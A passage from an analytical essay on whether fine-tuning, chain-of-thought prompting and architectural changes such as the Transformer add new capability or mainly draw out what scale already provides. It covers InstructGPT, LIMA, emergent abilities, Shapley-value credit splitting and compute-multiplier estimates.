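| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), % | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension), F1 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
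| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs), F1 | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English translation, BLEU | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

Fine-tuning left the small model about as good as before, or slightly worse, and still far behind the large one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports an even larger gap on a simple editing task, removing offensive words from a sentence after receiving written feedback. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT succeeded 38.5% and 35.6% of the time, respectively.

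The preference result still reflects a real improvement, because more than half of the customers' requests asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a modest answer to the question is more useful than a polished continuation of something else. Tuning also improved more than style. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a compute multiplier for the tuning would depend almost entirely on the test used to calculate it. It would exceed 100 based on the contractors' votes and be close to 1 based on HellaSwag.

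### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to behave, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the rest from an academic collection. The set held about 750,000 tokens. The model they selected had made at most ten passes over it, which would take roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

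On 300 test prompts, human raters judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better responses helped, while a larger quantity alone did little. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. ("Alignment" here just means fine-tuning a model into an assistant.)

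In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared tuned models with their base models token by token. They had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token that the chat version chose next. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings. The two models usually agreed on the tokens that carried an answer's facts.

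These percentages may make the difference look smaller than it is. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and a single one can decide whether a model begins an answer or repeats the question. The base model also had the tuned model's text to follow at every step. Lin and colleagues therefore also tried to get an assistant out of base models without changing any parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of the assistant's role and three sample exchanges before each request, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5:

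| Base model | With the URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On this test, a one-page prompt worked as well as fine-tuning for the two stronger base models. The prompt depended partly on fine-tuning, because Lin and colleagues styled its sample answers after those of models such as ChatGPT. They also warn that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and work as interactive agents.

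An experiment on imitation reached a similar conclusion. In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reporting that they had nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of broad imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. Using a larger base model improved the scores far more than adding imitation data did.

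Narrow imitation worked much better. When the team trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 short factual questions, its accuracy on similar questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Those examples are very unlikely to have contained most of the answers in the test, so the training probably helped the model use facts it had already learned. If so, both results support the elicitation reading, since fine-tuning drew out existing knowledge in the narrow case but failed to add what pretraining had left out in the broad one.

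### Gains that continue past the first hundred examples

Much of this evidence comes from people or models judging which answer is better, so it may mainly measure the style that the hypothesis says fine-tuning teaches. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

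They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy answered 14.7% correctly and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers by LIMA's method, it rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's better 0.24% of the time. Because LIMA's method so strongly favored the less accurate model, it can't establish whether fine-tuning improves reasoning.

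To test knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the model's pretraining cutoff. They fine-tuned a copy of the base model on multi-step questions that contained no facts from after the cutoff, then gave both models the relevant event in the prompt. On questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news item, the base model scored 34% and the fine-tuned copy scored 71%.

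That looks like a new skill, though format explains part of the gap. The base model scored only 49% on direct questions whose answers were in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain all its failures. Fine-tuning the base model on LIMA's general examples raised its score on the multi-step questions from 34% to 48%, more than a third of the way to 71%. The power law must also flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Defenders of the elicitation reading could also object that a single attempt is a poor measure of what a base model can do, an objection that became central to the dispute over reasoning models.

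Later work adds further evidence that the effects of fine-tuning are not purely superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the changes from alignment into superficial and deeper parts, and finds that the superficial part is large but does not account for some of the gains in reasoning and in using context. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on logic problems kept reaching longer chains of reasoning as training compute grew. Doubling the length took about twice the compute in the simplest logic and six times in the richest.

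### Measuring how much fine-tuning adds

The two sides partly talk past each other because "superficial" has no fixed meaning. A thousand examples may seem few beside trillions of pretraining tokens, and 7,500 may seem many if accuracy is still rising. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common unit, the length of a computer program. Let score(P_θ) be the score that a program P achieves on task T when it can use a model with parameters θ. The complexity of reaching a score of δ is then

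C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest P with score(P_θ) ≥ δ

The program can include a prompt, compressed training examples or parameter changes, all of which count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. LIMA's examples and the URIAL prompt can both be measured by this length.

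Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues set an upper limit by searching for short programs that worked. They used three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of the tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is about 90,000 times as large.

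They also compared the same models before and after their developers' post-training. Pretraining had already made strong scores reachable, but reaching a base model's best scores typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, kilobytes were often enough for the same scores. This partly supports both camps, because the pretrained model supplies most of the information, but the part that post-training adds can be a thousand or more times larger than a prompt. The researchers decline to set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

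### Latent, cheap and obvious

People arguing about InstructGPT often switch between claiming that the capability was latent in the base model, that the technique needed little compute and data, and that it was obvious. OpenAI linked the first two claims in its 2022 announcement. It suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that training with under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining can teach a model little that is new.

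Fine-tuning's low compute use is weaker evidence than it seems that the capability was already latent. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on their 100 recent events, its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. This was memorisation and took very little compute, but the facts can't have been latent, because the events happened after the pretraining data ended. A latent capability can also take a lot of compute to bring out. The combination of a safe is only a few digits long, yet finding it may take a million attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, program length, leaves out this search because it counts only the finished program. OpenAI's argument would also weaken as developers spent a larger share of their compute on post-training, even if the later techniques still only elicited existing capabilities.

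The best evidence that instruction following was latent in GPT-3 is that it could often do the same tasks with careful prompting. For example, it correctly answered one question about a piece of code about half the time, while InstructGPT was more reliable. On reasoning, tests with right answers give mixed evidence. InstructGPT certainly took little compute, and Ouyang and colleagues put its cost, including data collection, at a fraction of what GPT-3 cost to train. It still needed months of work by people who could judge tens of thousands of responses, an input that FLOP figures omit.

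Researchers had trained models with human feedback since 2017, first for simulated robots and Atari games and later for summaries, so the general idea behind InstructGPT predated GPT-3. Making it work for a broad assistant took several discoveries, such as the need to mix in pretraining text. The more obvious approach was to fine-tune on the large collections of academic datasets that already existed. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, and the results were worse than those from their 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

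The elicitation reading requires only that the capability was latent, so it can still hold even if the technique was expensive or hard to find. InstructGPT is harder to reconcile with the fixed-recipe reading, because the recipe changed and the change helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

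## Chain-of-thought prompting and techniques that work only in large models

OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 even when the tuned model had only 1.3 billion parameters. But other techniques from the same years helped only large models, and sometimes made small ones worse. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a model how to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On a test of school mathematics, it tripled the largest model's score but slightly lowered the score of a model about seventy times smaller. Such gains are hard to credit to either the technique or scale alone, because neither achieved much without the other.

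### A prompt that shows the steps

An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs sample questions with bare answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the sample answer is 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and it answered 27. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the sample answer, which now explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

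For most of the mathematics tests, the researchers wrote eight such examples by hand, and they did not train any models. They tried the prompt on five model families: GPT-3 (probably in its InstructGPT versions), LaMDA, PaLM, UL2 and Codex. The scores below are percentages of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Bare answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
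| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps only at around 100 billion parameters. In their own results, though, it tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters but raised LaMDA's by only 8 points at more than twice that size, so something besides parameter count mattered. The threshold also depended on the task. UL2 gained almost nothing on GSM8K but rose from 34.2% to 51.4% on a set of commonsense questions.

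Small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense. When asked how many 6-inch pieces come from a 4-foot wire, even the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

A chain of thought also uses more inference compute, because the model writes more tokens. To test whether the extra compute explained the gain, the researchers had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning. It scored 6.4%, compared with 6.5% when it gave only the answer and 14.3% when it reasoned first. The number of dots matched only the length of the equation needed, so the test added less compute than a full chain would. Still, the model scored 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer, which also suggests that the extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

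This is good evidence for the elicitation reading. Eight examples can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so the largest PaLM must already have been able to carry out the steps. The evidence supports the fixed-recipe reading less well, since PaLM gained only 13 points from a 67-fold increase in parameters when the examples showed only answers.

### FLAN and thousand-layer networks

Jason Wei, first author of the chain-of-thought paper, had seen a similar pattern a few months earlier. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, the instruction tuning on academic datasets that OpenAI later compared with InstructGPT. The researchers sorted 62 datasets into groups by type of task, fine-tuned a model on some groups and tested it on others to see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general or only to do the tasks it was trained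 on.

FLAN tuning substantially raised scores on the unseen tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them in models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning about 40 training tasks filled a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn what an instruction is. They did not test this explanation, and later work casts doubt on a hard capacity limit. *Go-tuning* (2022) describes a different fine-tuning method that improved smaller models on unseen tasks, enough to beat the 175-billion-parameter OPT on average, though large models kept a big lead on some of the more complicated datasets. The 8-billion-parameter limit therefore seems specific to FLAN's method.

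In a third case, from reinforcement learning for simulated robots, the dependence was reversed, and extra size did not help until researchers had the right design. Networks in this field usually have 2 to 5 layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) went up to 1,024.

They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises reaching goals without demonstrations or hand-written rewards. One network turns the agent's current state and a possible action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training makes the two lists more similar if the agent reached that goal later in the same attempt, and less similar if the goal comes from a different attempt. These two networks form the critic. A third network, the actor, learns to choose actions that make the critic's two lists similar.

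Very deep networks are hard to train because the training signal weakens or becomes unstable as it passes through many layers. Wang and colleagues combined three known remedies. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output,

h_(i+1) = h_i + F_i(h_i)

so each block learns only a correction, F_i, and the signal has a direct path past it. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Swish is a smooth activation function, the non-linear step that follows each layer, and replaces the more common ReLU.

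With all three in place, going from 4 to 64 layers raised the time a simulated humanoid spent near its goal from about 13 steps in 1,000 to 649. An ant-like robot in a large maze went from 61 steps to 441. Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The 4-layer humanoid threw itself at the goal, while the 16-layer one walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it. When the team went to 1,024 layers, the actor's training became unstable, so they kept it at 512 and used the full depth only for the critic.

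Depth helped much less when Wang and colleagues removed the normalisation or replaced Swish with ReLU, and they found the residual connections necessary too. SAC and TD3, two standard alternatives to contrastive learning, gained nothing from more than four layers. Contrastive learning itself gained little from depth when trained on a fixed set of recorded attempts.

The team also asked whether deep networks do better because they can represent more or because they explore more and so collect better data. They let one agent collect all the experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner clearly beat the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Better data and a larger network each helped little without the other, which is the same kind of dependence within what looks like a single increase in scale.

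### Whether the thresholds come from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The chain-of-thought paper described its result in these terms. If these thresholds in model size are real, they are evidence against the view that capability improves smoothly as models grow.

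Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

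Suppose a model writes a five-digit sum with one token per digit, and p is the chance that each digit is correct. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. On a small test, 3% can easily look like zero, so the ability then seems to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. Of the claimed emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, which required either an exact match with the right answer or the right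 option in a multiple-choice question.

Critics replied that the smooth metrics can fail to track whether a model can do a task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores about 1.5, where lower is better. One that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, half as much, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper also reports thresholds in pretraining loss that remain under continuous metrics. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly criticizes edit distance, which poorly distinguished easy word puzzles from hard ones and was only weakly related to solving them. The survey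 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and certain translations, still show jumps after a change of metric. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula partly explains the chain-of-thought result. The suddenness of the gain may be an artefact of scoring, but its dependence on scale is real. For example, a model might face a five-step problem that it could guess outright 5% of the time. If it gets each step right half the time, writing the steps out succeeds 3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. At 80% per step, it succeeds 33% of the time. Smooth improvement in the single steps turns a harmful technique into a very useful one, without any sudden change in the model.

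### Small models trained on reasoning

The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to prompting models that had not been trained to reason at length. Developers now train models to do this, and much smaller ones benefit. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, solved 43.8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME when it reasoned before answering. The AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. In 2022 the largest PaLM, with over 300 times as many parameters, solved 57% of a much easier set of problems.

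Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters now do far better still. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a large model's long solutions scored 88.5% on the same AIME, higher than some 32-billion-parameter models. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.3% on the 2026 AIME for a 3-billion-parameter model, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. An earlier 1.5-billion-parameter version, which *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) says cost under $8,000 to develop, beat the much larger DeepSeek R1 on the 2025 AIME. The VibeThinker figures come from the model's developer.

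Reasoning techniques can also help small models more than large ones, reversing the earlier pattern. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) tested models on questions about retrieved documents. Training on reasoning examples from the same field greatly improved models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters because they had lacked the ability to interpret the documents, which a 32-billion-parameter model mostly had already.

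Some techniques probably still work only above a certain model size. *CLASS-IT* (2025) applied instruction tuning to BabyLMs, very small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on the test task, but otherwise it brought no clear benefit, much as in FLAN's small models.

Large scale still contributed to these results, however. Xu and colleagues started from an existing base model and had stronger teacher models write several solutions to each problem. They kept the correct solutions, later concentrated on hard problems whose solutions ran to at least 5,000 tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning. The small model is cheap partly because large models had already been trained. Small models also compensate for their size by writing more. Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 18,600 tokens per AIME problem.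 By the 2N estimate, which leaves out the extra compute needed for long texts, this takes as much compute as the largest PaLM needed to write about 60 tokens.

Model size still matters for knowledge. VibeThinker-3B trails larger models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning compresses into few parameters, whereas facts need many. They base this hypothesis mainly on their own models, but it fits the scores. If it is right, the threshold observed in 2022 reflected how models were trained at the time, not a minimum size for step-by-step reasoning.

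### Dividing 50 points between an idea and scale

When an idea needs scale to work, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Take an invented example with round numbers.

| | Without the idea | With the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 10 |
| Large model | 20 | 60 |

The score rises by 50 points, from 10 to 60. If we add the idea first, it contributes nothing, and scale accounts for all 50 points. If we add scale first, it contributes 10 points, and the idea accounts for the other 40. Both calculations are correct, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order.

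One solution is to average each factor's contribution over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives the idea 20 of the 50 points and scale 30. But the average hides the main feature of the table, that 40 of the 50 points appear only when both are present. Splitting those 40 points equally is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

The same scores can also give different results, depending on how we count the ingredients. Suppose the idea consists of three parts that work only together, as the residual connections, normalisation and Swish nearly did. Averaging over every order of adding the four ingredients gives the three parts 30 points between them and scale 20. If we keep the idea whole and split scale into parameters and data, neither of which helps without the other, the idea gets about 13 points and scale 37.

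PaLM's results on GSM8K nearly match the invented table. The score rose by 52 points between the 8-billion-parameter model with bare answers and the 540-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought. Chain-of-thought prompting accounts for −0.8 points of that gain if it is added before scale and 39.0 if it is added after, for an average of 19.1 points, or 37%. If the comparison starts from the 62-billion-parameter model instead, the two figures are 20.3 and 39.0, and the average is 29.7 of 47.3 points, or 63%. Someone could therefore make either scale or prompting look more important by choosing the starting model.

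Changing the unit of measurement would not remove the problem here, though it sometimes does. Patel and Han's gains from data and model recipes, for example, nearly added up in benchmark points but did not multiply neatly in compute. Here, the idea makes no difference to the small model and a large difference to the big one, and that pattern holds on any scale that keeps higher scores higher. So the question of whether the gain came from the idea or from scale has no single answer, for the same reason that nobody can say what share of a product comes from one of its factors.

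Narrower questions can be answered because they hold either model size or prompting method fixed. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 39 points at 540 billion parameters but did not improve it at 8 billion. Growing the model from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 13 points when it gave only an answer and 53 when it used a chain of thought. Neither change alone would have raised the score above 18%. A developer choosing between a larger model and work on a new technique needs figures like these, with its current model as the starting point.

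Small experiments would not have predicted the gain. A laboratory that tried the prompt only on models of up to 8 billion parameters would have concluded that it does harm, and would have rejected FLAN for the same reason. This counts against the any-input reading, under which a curve fitted to small runs should hold for larger ones.

Finally, we can ask how many times larger a model would have to be to reach the same score without chain-of-thought prompting. With bare answers, PaLM gained about 8 points when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters. If every further ninefold increase added another 8, it would have needed tens of thousands of times more parameters to reach 56.9%. Two data points are far too few to trust this extrapolation, but the results do show that the factor depends on model size, since it is about 1 at 8 billion parameters and enormous at 540 billion. The Transformer's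 advantage over earlier networks also grew with compute, so it is scale-dependent in the same sense.

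## From LSTM to Transformer: counting ideas as extra compute

Until 2017 the standard neural network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates after every token. The Transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention to access all the earlier tokens directly, and in training it processes every position in a text at once. Google researchers introduced it for translation, and within a few years it had replaced the LSTM in nearly all large language models.

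The Transformer was a new idea, but researchers usually state its value as a compute multiplier over the LSTM. Forecasters count it, like other improvements, towards effective compute. The objection is that this accounting credits scaling with every idea.

### A multiplier that grows with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines a compute multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), because the multiplier may vary with scale. The new method trained with compute C/f(C) matches the old method trained with compute C.

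Suppose that the reducible loss of each method follows a power law, A/C^a for the old one and B/C^b for the new one. The two losses are equal when

A / C^a = B / (C/f)^b

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier f is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, f grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early Transformer, so a/b is about 0.75 and f grows as C^0.25. Ten times the compute raises f by a factor of about 1.8, and a million times the compute by a factor of about 32.

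In this formula, C is the old method's compute. Developers normally know the new method's compute instead, because nobody trains a giant LSTM for comparison. The multiplier grows as the new method's compute raised to the power b/a − 1. That exponent is one third here, so a tenfold increase in the new method's compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 2.2.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure all improvements to pretraining at once. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on the same few bodies of text. Then they changed the Chinchilla law so that each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

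N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and n and d are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute from better methods grows at the rate n + d. The data did not give reliable separate estimates of n and d, but they gave a usable estimate of the sum. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

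Halving at that pace from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a factor of about 22,000. (Later work often quotes this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.) Physical compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for lower loss, and attributed 60–95% to compute scaling and 5–40% to better algorithms.

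They call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Their model also can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better text. They estimate that the Transformer alone accounts for only a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This corresponds to a reduction in loss of less than 5%, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that achieving the same reduction through scale would take about seven times as much compute.

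Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the model assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. In reality, methods differ, and laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and understates progress. If good methods let a laboratory stay ahead with less data, the fit overstates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit estimated 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, though he warns that the exact sizes of the errors depend on his assumptions.

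Whitfill also found a reason to think the estimate of progress may be too high. The exponent for data was about 0.37 in experiments that held the method fixed, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Their model calculates progress in the use of data by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill presents this as a preliminary analysis, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues suspect that the range of model sizes in their data is the cause.

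Taken literally, a ninefold cut in the growth rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. That is less than the gain Gundlach and colleagues later measured between an LSTM and a modern Transformer in very small models, so the full correction is probably too large. Ho still called the objection potentially devastating for his own paper in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess, now including post-training, was that better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

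A simpler approach is to pick a fixed score and track the least compute that reaches it each year. This avoids most of the statistics, but the result depends heavily on which score is picked. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy at classifying images halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, the halving time was 0.67 months.

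### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, 1.44 times with an older way of encoding word order, 1.67 times with a simpler optimiser than Adam, and 1.87 times with the signal normalised after each block instead of before it. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

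Multiplied together with the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, these gains should have made the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern network work best together, so removing one hurts efficiency more than introducing it originally helped. Including published estimates for better text, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only part of the model, brings the total gain to about 76 times, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

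The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. By extending the fitted curves, they estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017. They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. In the revised version of their paper, the gains at that scale are as follows.

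| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan and colleagues' split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the total gain is the product of the multipliers. The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the gain. The total still differs from Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

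The gain from the Chinchilla change depends on scale for a different reason than the Transformer's gain does. Kaplan and colleagues' advice was nearly right at the scale of their own experiments, but following it wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. To measure this waste, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla law is correct. They split a compute budget by the old advice, calculate the resulting loss, and find the smaller budget that would reach the same loss under the best split. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 1 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

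Those figures assume that developers followed the advice exactly. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but the advice would have called for over 2 trillion at the same compute. The formula gives a multiplier of about 25 at that compute, while Ho and colleagues calculate only about 4 for a model of PaLM's scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what split many developers used.

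### Progress without a new idea

When a method's efficiency multiplier grows with compute, scaling alone can look like a series of inventions. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer, invents nothing more, and trains a larger one every year. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year. The formula for f roughly accounts for this rate, because the multiplier rises with about the cube root of the new method's compute. The compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is 0%.

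The 0% figure depends on mixture-of-experts networks having a constant advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP. If either study is right, the developer would appear to progress against both baselines without inventing anything.

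The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and took around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate to about a hundred thousand times that compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total would change from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. An abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML gave the total as 6,930. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

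The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the Transformer's advantage on longer texts. They did not vary the training data, although Patel and Han found a larger gain from data than from model recipes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats Gundlach and colleagues' result as conclusive evidence that past progress favoured large scales. Ho's essay calls the extrapolation heroic, and his caution seems right for the headline totals. But the increase from 7.9 to 29 lies within the range the team measured.

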